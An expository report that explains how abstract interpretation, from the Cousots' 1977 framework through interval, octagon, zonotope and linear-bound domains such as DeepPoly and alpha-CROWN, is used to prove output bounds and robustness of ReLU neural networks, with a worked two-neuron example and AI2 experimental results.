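# What abstract interpretation teaches about bounding the behaviour of neural networks

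## What abstract interpretation is and what it means to bound a network

Abstract interpretation is a mathematical theory for proving facts about everything a program can do, without running it on every input. Patrick and Radhia Cousot developed it in Grenoble in the 1970s, and industrial tools based on it now check aircraft control software for errors such as division by zero. Since 2018 researchers have applied the same ideas to neural networks to compute guaranteed limits on a network's outputs over a whole set of inputs.

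Programs and neural networks both map a set of possible inputs to a set of possible outputs. Approximation is needed because these sets are usually too large to list. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) uses images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each image has 784 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1. If every pixel may shift by up to 0.1, the permitted images form an infinite set. Even after rounding to numbers a computer can store, far too many remain to try one by one.

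An analyser therefore computes a simpler, larger set that is guaranteed to contain every output. If every member of this set is acceptable, that proves every real output is acceptable. If some member is unacceptable, the analysis is inconclusive, because that member may be a real output or the simplification may have added it.

For programs, some loss of this kind is unavoidable. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) explains that, by Rice's theorem, no tool can decide for every program whether it is correct. A tool has to give up full automation, handle only some programs, or sometimes raise a false alarm about a correct one. Abstract interpretation accepts the false alarms. Many questions about networks are easier in principle. *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* (Singh, Laurel and colleagues, 2025) notes that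 robustness is decidable for the common networks with ReLU activations, although the problem is NP-complete. Approximation saves time on these networks, whereas for programs in general it makes an automatic answer possible.

### The 1977 framework

Abstract interpretation began with intervals. According to Giacobazzi and Ranzato (2021), in *History of Abstract Interpretation*, Radhia Rezig, who later married Patrick Cousot, sketched in 1974 how to track a lower and an upper bound for each number in a program. An internal report followed in September 1975. Cousot and Cousot (1977), in *Abstract interpretation*, then gave the theory its general form. They modelled program properties as elements of an ordered structure and each elementary construct as an order-preserving function on that structure, then solved the resulting equations to obtain the properties of the whole program. They presented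 this as a single account of analysis techniques that had seemed unrelated.

In abstract interpretation, the concrete domain consists of sets of actual values, ordered by inclusion. Singh and colleagues give the example of {(0, 1), (3, −9)}, a set of value pairs for two variables x3 and x4. The abstract domain is a family of simple descriptions, each standing for a set of values. Boxes, with one interval per variable, are the simplest useful family.

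Two functions connect the sides. Abstraction, written α, maps a set of values to a description that covers it. For the two pairs above, α gives x3 in [0, 3] and x4 in [−9, 1]. Concretisation, written γ, maps a description back to the set of all values it stands for. Here γ returns the full rectangle, including points such as (1, 0) that were not in the original set. These extra points appear because four numbers cannot describe an arbitrary set exactly.

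In the classical theory α and γ form a Galois connection. This means that for every set C and every description a,

α(C) ⊑ a exactly when C ⊆ γ(a),

where ⊑ orders descriptions from more to less precise. In words, a description covers C if and only if it is at least as large as α(C), so α(C) is the smallest description that covers C. Applying α and then γ gives what mathematicians call a closure operator, which has three properties that are easy to see with boxes. A larger set never has a smaller bounding box, the box always contains the set, and drawing the bounding box of a box changes nothing.

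In some useful families of shapes, a set may have no smallest shape that contains it. For example, there is no smallest convex polygon around a disc, since one can always cut off another corner. Singh and colleagues report that this is typical of the domains used for networks, and that most of these domains do not form a lattice, the ordered structure that program analysis normally assumes. They therefore require only that C ⊆ γ(α(C)), which means that the shape α assigns to C must contain all of C but need not be the smallest that does.

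That guarantee has to survive computation. Let F be an operation on sets of actual values, such as adding one to every member. An abstract transformer T for F is a rule that works on descriptions alone, and T is sound if

F(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(T(a)) for every description a.

For intervals, the sum of [l, u] and [l′, u′] is [l + l′, u + u′]. Multiplying [l, u] by a constant c gives the interval from the smaller to the larger of cl and cu, because a negative c swaps the ends. Applying an increasing function g to [l, u] gives [g(l), g(u)]. The soundness proofs for these rules are short. For sums, if l ≤ x ≤ u and l′ ≤ y ≤ u′, adding the inequalities gives l + l′ ≤ x + y ≤ u + u′.

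Sound rules can also be applied in sequence without losing soundness. Suppose T1 is sound for F1 and T2 is sound for F2. Then F1 maps every value in γ(a) into γ(T1(a)), and F2 maps every value in γ(T1(a)) into γ(T2(T1(a))). We therefore only have to prove soundness for each kind of operation, not for the whole program or network, however large it is.

Precision does not carry over in the same way when transformers are applied in sequence. A transformer is best if no other sound transformer in the same domain gives a tighter result, and Singh and colleagues note that applying two best transformers in a row may not be the best transformer for the combined operation. When computing step by step in the domain loses no precision compared with abstracting the exact result at the end, the literature calls this completeness. This report calls it domain completeness.

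### Networks and queries

A feed-forward network is a chain of layers in which the output of one layer is the input of the next. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) describes a layer by a weight matrix A, a bias vector b and an activation function g. The layer turns an input vector x into g(Ax + b). In a ReLU network, each layer's activation function is either the identity or the rectified linear unit, ReLU(t) = max(0, t), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

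Bollig uses two small networks of the same shape to show why analysis is necessary. The first computes ReLU(x1 − x2), ReLU(x2) and ReLU(−x2), then adds the first two values and subtracts the third. Since ReLU(x2) − ReLU(−x2) equals x2, the result is the larger of x1 and x2. The second, with weights such as 0.33, 1.13 and −1.03, returns 3.049 on (3, 2), 9.026 on (4, 9) and 92.79 on (4, 93). It appears to approximate the maximum, but three evaluations cannot establish how large its error is on other inputs, and reading the weights doesn't help. Trained networks resemble the second example but have many more weights.

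Either network can be written as a short program of assignments with no loops, so abstract interpretation, as introduced in 1977, applies to it directly. The analyser needs one abstract transformer for the affine step Ax + b and another for the activation.

A verification query consists of a network f, an input set φ and an output condition ψ. The property holds if f(x) satisfies ψ for every x in φ, that is, if f(φ) ⊆ ψ. A verifier may return a proof, a counterexample (a point of φ whose output violates ψ) or "unknown". A verifier has decision completeness if, given enough time, it would prove or refute the property in every query. This differs from the completeness of a domain.

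The field's annual competition scores a wrong answer far below no answer. Under the rules described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), a correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, "unknown" earns nothing, and an incorrect result loses 150. Each query also has a time limit. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must back up its claim, since anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it.

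The usual query is local robustness, which is defined for a test input c that the network correctly classifies as class y, and a radius ε. The input set is the box of all x that differ from c by at most ε in each coordinate. The output condition is that class y still has the highest score. For each rival class k, the verifier looks for the minimum of the margin f(x)_y − f(x)_k over the box, and the network is robust at c if all these minima are positive.

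Bounding a network here means finding a number that its output provably cannot cross for any input in a given set. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, state the task as computing a provable lower bound on the minimum of a linear function of the outputs. If the lower bound is positive, so is the minimum, so a proof does not require finding the exact minimum, which is the hard part.

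A query can cover a whole region of inputs without being built from small changes to a recorded test input. Albarghouthi describes one for an aircraft collision-avoidance network, which scores possible manoeuvres and selects the one with the lowest score. If an intruder is at least 55,947 feet away and moving slowly while the aircraft itself is fast, the score for doing nothing should be below 1,500.

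### A running example

A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is enough to see where precision goes. Let

f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2)

with both inputs between −1 and 1, so that the input set is the box [−1, 1] × [−1, 1]. Write z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2 for the values that enter the ReLUs, and h1 and h2 for the values that leave them.

In interval arithmetic, the sum rule gives z1 in [−1, 1] + [−1, 1] = [−2, 2]. Since −x2 also lies in [−1, 1], the same rule gives z2 in [−2, 2]. Both intervals contain negative and positive numbers, so both neurons are unstable, meaning that no single linear piece of the ReLU applies across the whole box. ReLU is increasing, so the analyser applies it to the endpoints and gets [0, 2] for both h1 and h2. Adding these two intervals gives [0, 4] for the output.

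| Quantity | Interval computed | True range |
|---|---|---|
| z1 = x1 + x2 | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |
| z2 = x1 − x2 | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |
| h1 = ReLU(z1) | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| h2 = ReLU(z2) | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| f = h1 + h2 | [0, 4] | [0, 2] |

The true range of f is [0, 2]. The output is never negative, and the input (−1, 0) gives 0. Since ReLU(t) is at most |t|, f is at most |x1 + x2| + |x1 − x2|. That sum equals twice the larger of |x1| and |x2|, so it is at most 2 on this box. The input (1, 0) gives exactly 2, and f takes every value in between because it is continuous.

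Every row of the table except the last is exact. The value z1 reaches 2 only at the input (1, 1), where z2 is 0, and z2 reaches 2 only at (1, −1), where z1 is 0. The two intervals don't record how z1 and z2 are related, so the final addition has to allow for both maxima at once. The pairs (z1, z2) that can occur fill a diamond of area 8, while the box made from the two intervals has area 16. Half of the box therefore consists of pairs that no input produces, including the corner (2, 2), which gives the bound of 4. A relational domain, such as zonotopes or polyhedra, can record constraints between variables and so remove some or all of the excess, but it takes more computation.

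The interval [0, 4] proves that f never exceeds 5. It can't prove that f never exceeds 3, although this is true, so the analysis answers "unknown". The answer is also "unknown" for the false claim that f never exceeds 1.5, but evaluating f at (1, 0) refutes it, since f equals 2 there. Together, the interval and the evaluation show that the maximum of f is between 2 and 4.

For neural networks, this procedure is called interval bound propagation. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) ranks it as the verifier that needs the least computation among those that may return "unknown".

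### Bounds as measurement

Robust accuracy on a whole test set can also be bounded from both sides. It is the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly and continues to classify correctly under every permitted perturbation. Computing it exactly would mean answering a hard query for each input. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) explains that certified accuracy, the share of inputs that are classified correctly and provably stay so, is a lower bound on robust accuracy. Attacks give an upper bound. An attack searches the permitted set for a misclassified point, often by projected gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the input in the direction that most increases the network's error and pulls it back whenever it leaves the set. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) observes that if the attack succeeds on some fraction of the inputs, at most the remaining fraction can be robust.

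Suppose a test set has 1,000 inputs. A verifier proves 550 of them robust, and an attack finds a misclassified point for 300 (counting any input that the network gets wrong without a perturbation). Robust accuracy is then between 55% and 70%. The other 150 inputs are undecided. Some may be robust, but the analyser is too coarse to prove it. Others may have adversarial points that the attack missed. A more precise analyser can raise the lower bound, and a stronger attack can lower the upper bound. Given enough time, a verifier with decision completeness would decide all 150 and give the exact robust accuracy.

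Certified accuracy therefore depends on both the network and the analyser. Chiu and colleagues tested five networks trained on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, with perturbations limited in Euclidean length. On the same networks, their new bounding method improved verified accuracy over earlier methods by 17% to 57.5%, and by 27% to 63.5% when they also split queries into cases. A low certified accuracy may mean that the network is fragile or that the bounds are loose, and comparing it with accuracy under attack helps to tell which.

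The bracket is also exact only for the inputs in the test set. Applying it to new inputs of the same kind adds sampling error, about three percentage points either way for a sample of 1,000, and no proof about the individual inputs reduces that error.

### What program analysis usually relies on

Abstract interpretation matured through its use on programs, where it succeeded largely because useful facts about code tend to involve few variables at a time. For example, an index stays below the length of an array, or two counters differ by a constant. An analyser can track a small number of such relations and ignore the rest. Astrée, an analyser for the C code in aircraft, combines more than 40 abstract domains, each for a particular aspect of the code, and Urban and Miné report that it handles programs of a few million lines with very few false alarms. In a fully connected layer of a neural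 network, by contrast, each neuron takes input from every neuron in the previous layer.

People also write code to be understood. When Astrée raises a false alarm, an engineer can read the relevant lines, work out which relation the analysis is missing and add it. Individual neurons have no comparable meaning, as Singh and colleagues stress, so an engineer has little to read in a network.

Verification also requires a specification. The C language standard already defines division by zero as an error, so nobody has to write a specification to show that a program never does it. No such standard exists for image classifiers. Albarghouthi remarks that we cannot define mathematically what it is to recognise a cat, which is why people train networks to do it. Robustness is a partial substitute, but a robust network can still misidentify cats. Albarghouthi is among the researchers who consider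 specification harder than verification.

Loops look like less of a problem in networks than in programs. Giacobazzi and Ranzato, following the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, write that the main challenge in proving programs correct is to find strong enough invariants, which are properties that remain true each time round a loop. Much of the 1977 theory deals with this, including widening, which extrapolates a growing sequence of abstract values so that the analysis of a loop is guaranteed to stop. Feed-forward networks have no loops, and a standard recurrent network repeats its step only as many times as its input has elements. But networks have a very large number of non-linear operations, and the analysis can lose precision at each one, as in the example above. For that reason, Singh and colleagues judge the classical relational domains, such as polyhedra, poorly suited to networks.

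## Geometric shapes for sets of activations, and what each costs

Interval analysis overestimated the running example because a box can't represent the fact that z1 and z2 never both reach 2 on the same input. Other shapes can, but they require more computation. How much they require depends mostly on three operations. An affine map carries a shape through a layer's Ax + b. A join produces one shape that covers two others, which a program analyser needs wherever the two branches of an if-statement meet. An inclusion test checks whether one shape lies inside another. Analysers use it to compare a result with a specification and to detect when a loop stops producing new values.

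### Intervals, octagons and polyhedra

A box in n dimensions takes 2n numbers to store. The join of two boxes is the smallest box containing both, found by taking the smaller lower bound and the larger upper bound in each coordinate. An inclusion test compares the same endpoints, so both operations take time proportional to n. Passing a box through a dense layer with n inputs and n outputs takes about n² multiplications, similar to running the layer. If the input set is a box, the interval for each output is exact, but the output box loses every relation between the outputs.

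Octagons add constraints on pairs of variables, of the form ±x ± y ≤ c. In two dimensions these constraints cut out a polygon with at most eight sides, hence the name. Miné, in *The Octagon Abstract Domain* (2006), stores them in a table with two rows and two columns per variable, one for x and one for −x, so that every constraint becomes a bound on a difference. These bounds can be added, so x − y ≤ 3 and y − w ≤ 2 together give x − w ≤ 5. Finding all such consequences is a shortest-path problem that takes time proportional to n³ for n variables. After this step, a join keeps the larger bound in each entry and an inclusion test compares the tables entry by entry, both in about n² steps. The join is again the smallest octagon containing the two being joined.

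Octagons lose precision on most affine maps. They are exact only when the new variable equals one old variable, possibly negated, plus a constant. Miné gives the example x := y − w, where y, w and y − w all lie between 0 and 10, so x does too. Plain interval arithmetic gives [−10, 10] for x. A more precise rule, which also bounds x ± y and x ± w, gives [−5, 10]. To get [0, 10], the analyser has to convert the octagon to a polyhedron and back, which takes exponential time in the worst case.

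The better rule is enough for the running example, where every weight is 1 or −1. Since z1 − x2 and z2 + x2 both equal x1, the analyser records z1 − x2 ≤ 1 and z2 + x2 ≤ 1. Adding the two gives z1 + z2 ≤ 2, one side of the diamond, and similar sums give the other three. The analyser can then treat each ReLU as an if-statement. If z1 ≥ 0, then h1 = z1, so h1 + z2 ≤ 2. If z1 < 0, then h1 = 0, so h1 + z2 equals z2, which is also at most 2. The join keeps h1 + z2 ≤ 2 because it holds in both cases. The same step for the second ReLU gives h1 + h2 ≤ 2, the exact upper bound on f.

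This success depends on the weights, and trained weights are almost never exactly 1 or −1. If z1 were x1 + 0.5·x2, the possible pairs (z1, z2) would form a parallelogram with two sides of slope −2, and no octagon has a side with that slope.

Polyhedra, which Patrick Cousot and Nicolas Halbwachs introduced in 1978, allow any linear inequality over any number of variables. Affine maps are exact, and the join of two polyhedra is the smallest polyhedron containing both. An analyser can test inclusion by solving one linear program per inequality. Some operations are easy on a list of inequalities and others on a list of corners, so analysers convert between the two, but one list can be far longer than the other. A box in n dimensions has 2n inequalities but 2ⁿ corners, or about 10²³⁶ corners for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. Miné describes the computational complexity of polyhedra as unbounded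 in theory and exponential in practice.

### Packs of variables

Even octagons are impractical for all the variables of a large program at once. Miné tested octagons inside the analyser Astrée on flight-control programs, one of which has 70,000 lines and 14,000 global variables. A single octagon covering those variables would need a table with 784 million entries.

Miné therefore divides the variables into small groups, called packs, and gives each pack its own octagon. An algorithm chooses the packs from the program's text. For each block of code, it collects the variables that occur together in simple arithmetic expressions. The assignment X = Y + Z puts all three variables in the block's pack, while X = 3 adds nothing because it doesn't relate X to any other variable. The algorithm also adds variables that a loop increments or decrements, so that the analysis can relate loop counters to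 each other.

The packs stay small however long the program is. For a program of 400,000 lines with 82,000 variables, the algorithm produced 12,964 packs averaging 3.3 variables, and the largest packs in any of the programs had a few dozen. The total time and memory therefore grow in proportion to the length of the program. On this program, octagons reduced the number of false alarms from 804 to zero. They also shortened the analysis from about 20 hours to 14, because the extra constraints let the main loop stabilise in fewer rounds. On one of the 70,000-line programs, four false alarms remained with or without octagons, but Miné never found a false alarm that only a more general linear constraint could remove.

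A dense layer has no such packs. Written as code, it is a block of assignments that each mention every input, so the same algorithm would put all the inputs and outputs into one pack. For a layer from 784 pixels to 200 neurons, the pack would have 984 variables, and finding all the consequences of its constraints would take on the order of a billion steps. That is feasible for one small layer, but the result would be of little use. A bound on z − x1 removes only x1's contribution to the uncertainty about z, which helps a great deal when z has two inputs but hardly at all when it has 784. Singh and colleagues report that octagons are as imprecise as boxes on the affine steps of networks and require more computation.

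Convolutional layers look more promising for packing because each neuron takes input from only a small patch of the image, though neighbouring patches overlap, so the packs would too. After a few layers, each value also depends on a large part of the image.

### Zonotopes

A zonotope writes each value as a centre plus a weighted sum of noise terms that range over [−1, 1]. Several values can share a noise term, which records how they vary together. In the running example, the inputs are x1 = ε1 and x2 = ε2, so

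z1 = ε1 + ε2 and z2 = ε1 − ε2.

These two expressions describe the diamond exactly. In general, an affine map multiplies the centre and each vector of weights by A, then adds b to the centre. The result is exact for any weights, and the map adds no noise terms.

Zonotopes suit networks for this reason, since most of a network's arithmetic consists of affine maps with arbitrary weights. Octagons handle these maps poorly, and polyhedra need much more computation. A zonotope with n values and p noise terms takes n(p + 1) numbers to store. A dense layer takes about n²p multiplications, as many as running the layer on p + 1 separate inputs. Ranges are also easy to compute. The range of a value c + a1ε1 + … + apεp is exactly c − r to c + r, where r = |a1| + … + |ap|.

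Deciding whether one zonotope lies inside another is co-NP-complete, so nobody expects an efficient method that always works. Analysers use this test for loops, so they rarely need it for feed-forward networks, which have none. For those networks, the analyser only has to check whether the output zonotope satisfies some linear inequalities, each of which takes one range calculation. CH-Zonotope, a variant for networks that iterate, has a faster containment test.

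Precision goes at the ReLUs. If a neuron is stable, the analyser either leaves its expression unchanged or replaces it with zero, and both are exact. For an unstable neuron with input z in [l, u], Singh and colleagues describe a popular rule. Take the line from (l, 0) to (u, u), which has slope λ = u/(u − l). The graph of the ReLU lies on or below this line. It also lies on or above the parallel line through the origin, because λ is between 0 and 1. The vertical distance between the two lines is μ = −lu/(u − l). The output of the ReLU is therefore λz plus an amount between 0 and μ, which the analyser writes with a new noise term:

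h = λz + μ/2 + (μ/2)·ε_new.

The rule aims to keep the area between the lines small. (Linear bound propagation allows the two lines to have different slopes.) In the running example l = −2 and u = 2 for both neurons, so λ = 1/2 and μ = 1. This gives

h1 = 1/2 + ε1/2 + ε2/2 + ε3/2
h2 = 1/2 + ε1/2 − ε2/2 + ε4/2
f = h1 + h2 = 1 + ε1 + ε3/2 + ε4/2.

The term ε2 cancels because h1 and h2 share it with opposite signs. The remaining weights add up to 2, so the zonotope range of f is [−1, 3].

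### No smallest zonotope

An analysis cannot always improve its result by choosing the smallest zonotope around the true set, because one may not exist. The pairs (h1, h2) that occur in the running example fill the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). Two zonotopes that contain this triangle are the square [0, 2] × [0, 2] and the parallelogram with corners (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 2) and (−2, 2). They overlap in exactly the triangle. A smallest enclosing zonotope would have to fit inside both, so it would have to be the triangle itself. This is impossible because a triangle lacks the central symmetry that every zonotope has.

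Which shape gives the tighter bound depends on the query. Over the square, h1 + h2 can be as large as 4, while over the parallelogram it ranges over [0, 2], which is the exact answer. For h1 alone, only the square gives the exact range.

A Galois connection requires smallest descriptions. In *Domain Precision in Galois Connection-less Abstract Interpretation*, Mastroeni and Pasqua name convex polyhedra and zonotopes as domains that analysers use without a Galois connection. The analysis can still be sound, because the condition for a sound transformer involves γ but not α.

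With a Galois connection, however, the best transformer for an operation F is to apply γ, then F, then α. A designer can derive a rule from this formula or measure a rule that needs less computation against it. Neither is possible for ReLU on zonotopes, which has no best transformer, so researchers have to devise rules by heuristics and compare them by experiment.

The second loss is monotonicity, the guarantee that a smaller input set never leads to a larger result. Suppose the interval for z1 narrows from [−2, 2] to [−1, 2]. The ReLU rule then uses λ = 2/3 and μ = 2/3, and its lower bound on h1 at z1 = −1 is −2/3, which is looser than the −1/2 it gave for the wider interval.

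### Combining shapes

Neither intervals nor zonotopes are always more precise. In the running example, the interval range of f is [0, 4] and the zonotope range is [−1, 3], so neither contains the other. The zonotope proves that f never exceeds 3, which the interval could not. But the band around each ReLU extends below zero, so the zonotope can't prove that f is never negative, although this is obvious from the formula.

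Singh and colleagues work through a similar network with two outputs, where the analyser has to prove that the first output is larger than the second. Intervals give [0.6, 2.3] for the first output and zonotopes give [0.56, 2.05], so again each shape gives the tighter bound at one end. Neither analysis can prove the property by comparing the ranges of the two outputs. But zonotopes, unlike intervals, express both outputs using shared noise terms, which partly cancel when the analyser subtracts the second expression from the first. The difference stays above 0.1, which proves the property.

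Every real output lies in both ranges, so it also lies in their intersection. For the running example, the intersection is [0, 3], which is narrower than either range alone. Program analysis extends this idea with the reduced product, which runs two domains side by side and exchanges information between them during the analysis, so each can tighten the other's results.

Exchanging bounds during the analysis can matter more than intersecting the results at the end. Suppose the network applied a further ReLU to f and then subtracted x1. Since f is never negative, the extra ReLU changes nothing. A zonotope analysis on its own starts from the range [−1, 3], treats the neuron as unstable, adds another noise term and ends with [−0.25, 2.5]. If the analyser takes the lower bound 0 from the interval analysis, it treats the neuron as stable and leaves the zonotope expression unchanged. Subtracting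 x1 = ε1 then leaves 1 + ε3/2 + ε4/2, which has range [0, 2], while the true range is [0, 1].

Octagons are an example of this construction. Miné points out that an octagon over n variables is a reduced product of 2n² tiny domains, one for each constraint of the form ±x ± y ≤ c. The shortest-path calculation exchanges information between them.

A finite union of shapes can be more precise than any single shape, since it need not be convex. The analyser applies an affine map to each member, and a join merges the two lists. But if the analyser splits every unstable neuron into its two cases, the list can double with each split. A practical analyser therefore limits the list to N members and replaces pairs of members with a single larger shape when the list exceeds that limit. Checking inclusion is also difficult, because several members may together cover a shape that none covers alone. For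 program analysis, Miné advises against exact unions, whose memory and time use is unbounded.

The table compares these options for a layer with n inputs and n outputs, leaving out constant factors in the running times.

| Shape | Numbers to store | Affine map | Join | Inclusion test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval | 2n | n², loses relations | Smallest box, n | n |
| Octagon | About 2n² | Exact only for copies of one variable, up to sign and constant | Smallest octagon, n² after an n³ step | n² after an n³ step |
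| Polyhedron | No limit | Exact, exponential at worst | Smallest polyhedron, exponential at worst | One linear program per inequality |
| Zonotope with p noise terms | n(p + 1) | Exact, n²p | No smallest result in general | co-NP-complete |
| Union of N zonotopes | N·n(p + 1) | Exact, N·n²p | Exact until the list exceeds N | No cheap exact test |

### AI2

*AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018) compared several of these shapes on networks that were large for the time. Its analyser, also called AI2, treats a network as a program made of affine maps and case distinctions. At each ReLU neuron it cuts the current shape into a part with z ≥ 0 and a part with z < 0, sets the coordinate to zero in the second part, and joins the two. A zonotope cut by a plane is usually not a zonotope, so both the cut and the join can add points that no input produces. The method works with any domain that supports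 affine maps, cuts and joins, so the team could change the shape and keep the rest of the analyser.

A small example in the paper shows the differences by applying the map that sends (x1, x2) to (2·x1 − x2, x2) to four points, (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2). The box around these points contains nine points with whole-number coordinates, the zonotope seven and the polyhedron five. The zonotope and the polyhedron are tight enough to prove that the first output is at least −2, but the box is not, because it allows −3.

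For the main experiments, Gehr and colleagues took ten images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. They allowed pixels close to full brightness to become brighter, each by its own amount. They used six thresholds for "close", which gave 60 queries per data set. The fully connected networks ranged from 3 layers of 20 neurons to 9 layers of 200, and the convolutional networks had up to 53,000 neurons.

On the largest fully connected MNIST network, boxes proved 11 of the 60 queries and zonotopes proved 43. On its CIFAR-10 counterpart, boxes proved 25 and zonotopes 35. Unions of up to 64 zonotopes proved more than single zonotopes at most thresholds. Every run with these three shapes finished within an hour, but polyhedra took several days on the smallest networks, which had about 60 neurons, so the results exclude them. On the convolutional MNIST network, boxes proved nothing at thresholds of 0.025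 and above, whereas zonotopes still proved 80% of the queries at 0.025 and 0.045. The gap was smaller on the convolutional CIFAR-10 network, and at the two largest thresholds both shapes proved the same queries.

Gehr and colleagues also ran Reluplex, a complete solver for ReLU networks, meaning that it can prove or refute any query it supports if given enough time. AI2 and Reluplex proved roughly the same queries on networks of up to about 600 neurons. On an MNIST network with 6 layers of 200 neurons, AI2 with unions of 64 zonotopes proved 57 of the 60 queries, while Reluplex proved 3 within its limit of one hour per query. On the largest network, Reluplex proved none but found counterexamples to some of the queries, for which AI2 could only have returned "unknown".

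These queries were mild. In one MNIST image, even the widest threshold affected only 84 of the 784 pixels. Ten images are also far too few to estimate a network's certified accuracy. The experiment is better evidence about the shapes, since all of them were tested on the same queries. Intervals were often too coarse, and polyhedra were often too slow.

The researchers then used AI2 to compare ways of training networks to resist attack. For each of 20 images, they took the direction a standard attack moves the image and looked for the longest line segment along that direction that AI2 could prove robust. A segment is a zonotope with one noise term, so the analysis starts from an exact description. The average provable length was 0.026 for an ordinary network and 0.209 for one trained on examples from projected gradient descent. As with certified accuracy, part of the difference may arise only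 because the second network is easier to analyse.

Later the same year, *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2018) presented DeepZ, a zonotope analyser with rules designed for networks. It uses the band with slope λ in place of AI2's cuts and joins, and has similar rules for the smooth activations tanh and sigmoid. On a network with 88,500 hidden neurons, where every input could change by up to 0.1, DeepZ reached 97% verification accuracy and took 133 seconds on average.

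## How linear bounds pass through layers, and why they loosen

In the running example, the zonotope analysis could not prove that f is never negative, because its two lines around each ReLU had to be parallel. Linear bound propagation also bounds each neuron by linear expressions, but the upper and lower bounds can have different slopes.

### One ReLU between straight lines

Suppose that z lies in [l, u] with l < 0 < u, and let h = ReLU(z). Three inequalities describe the smallest convex set that contains the graph:

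h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, and h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The linear bounds form a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), called the triangle relaxation. The zonotope rule also uses the line along the triangle's upper edge.

*An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) presented DeepPoly, an analyser that keeps the upper line but only one of the two lower lines. CROWN, which another group developed at around the same time, does the same. With both lower lines, a neuron that adds up k unstable neurons would have up to 2ᵏ lower bounds, one for each way of choosing a line per neuron, and the next layer would multiply them again. DeepPoly instead stores, for each neuron, one upper and one lower linear expression in earlier neurons, along with the numbers l and u.

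The remaining lower line may have slope 0 or slope 1. DeepPoly picks the one that leaves the smaller area below the upper line, which means slope 0 if u ≤ −l and slope 1 otherwise. Slopes in between are sound too, since αz ≤ max(0, z) for every α between 0 and 1. The area for slope α is

(u − l)/2 · ((1 − α)u − αl).

This expression is linear in α, so an endpoint always gives the smallest area. The zonotope rule sets α = u/(u − l), which never gives a smaller area than DeepPoly's choice. Minimising area is only a rule of thumb, because a line with a larger area can give a better final bound.

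### Substituting back to the input

Affine layers need no approximation, because the analyser records the formula z = Ax + b. To get a numerical bound from a chain of these formulas and ReLU lines, it uses back-substitution. To bound c1·h1 + … + ck·hk from above, the analyser replaces each hi by its upper line if ci is positive and by its lower line if ci is negative. It then replaces each z by its affine formula in the previous layer's outputs and collects terms. It repeats both steps until only the network's inputs remain, then sets each input to whichever end of its interval makes the expression largest.

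In the running example both ReLUs have l = −2 and u = 2, so the upper line is z/2 + 1 and the lower line has slope 0. Therefore

f = h1 + h2 ≤ (z1/2 + 1) + (z2/2 + 1) = x1 + 2 ≤ 3,

where x2 has cancelled, and f ≥ 0 + 0 = 0. The result is [0, 3], which the previous section could reach only by intersecting intervals with zonotopes. (These two neurons are also the first part of the worked example in the DeepPoly paper, which gives the same range.) The true maximum is 2, at the input (1, 0). There z1 and z2 both equal 1, where the upper line gives 1.5 and the ReLU gives 1, so each neuron contributes half of the excess.

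Linear bounds are also slightly tighter than zonotopes on the two-output network from the previous section. In their 2025 monograph, Singh and colleagues obtain a lower bound of 0.2 on the difference between the outputs using linear bounds, compared with 0.11 using zonotopes.

The analyser needs l and u for every ReLU before it can draw any lines. Interval arithmetic could supply them, but running back-substitution from each neuron usually gives tighter values. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020) explains that these intermediate bounds determine whether the analyser can treat a ReLU exactly and, if it can't, how much precision it loses.

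Computing the bounds l and u also takes most of the analysis time. According to the monograph, the time to bound one neuron is proportional to the number of layers and to the square of the layer width. A network with L layers of n neurons has nL neurons to bound, so the total is about n³L², compared with n²L for intervals. Analysers can reduce this by stopping the back-substitution after a few layers. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) describes a variant called CROWN-IBP, which computes l and u with interval arithmetic and uses back-substitution only for the outputs.

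### Lower slopes as parameters

No single rule for an unstable ReLU is best in this domain. Lower lines with slopes 0 and 1 are both sound, so a best rule would have to be at least as tight as both. That would require the triangle, which needs two lower lines, and the domain allows only one. Alpha-CROWN therefore gives each unstable neuron its own lower slope α between 0 and 1 and searches for the slopes that give the best bound for the query.

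The best slopes differ from query to query, even on the running example. For f itself, the lower bound is −2 times the larger of α1 and α2, so slope 0 for both neurons is the only choice that gives the exact minimum of 0. Now take the quantity f − x1, whose minimum is also 0. Substituting the lower lines gives

f − x1 ≥ (α1 + α2 − 1)x1 + (α1 − α2)x2 ≥ −|α1 + α2 − 1| − |α1 − α2|.

All four combinations of slopes 0 and 1 give −1. Setting both slopes to 1/2 gives the exact bound, 0, but DeepPoly's area rule never produces a slope of 1/2.

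Alpha-CROWN adjusts the slopes much as training adjusts weights. It computes the bound, finds the direction in which changing the slopes improves it, takes a step, and moves any slope outside [0, 1] back to the nearest endpoint. Every choice of slopes in [0, 1] gives a valid bound, so the search can stop at any time. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) presents the lower line in this general form, with DeepPoly as the special case where each slope is 0 or 1.

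For a network with one hidden layer and fixed l and u, the search over slopes can recover all the precision lost by dropping a lower line. For a given input, the largest value of αz over all permitted slopes is max(0, z), which is also the lower bound given by the triangle's two lower lines together. Because the expression is linear in the slopes for a fixed input and linear in the input for fixed slopes, the minimax theorem implies that the best slopes give the same bound as a linear program with the full triangle. The triangle still limits how tight the bound can be for methods that relax neurons one at a time, as *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) points out.

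### Smooth activations and softmax

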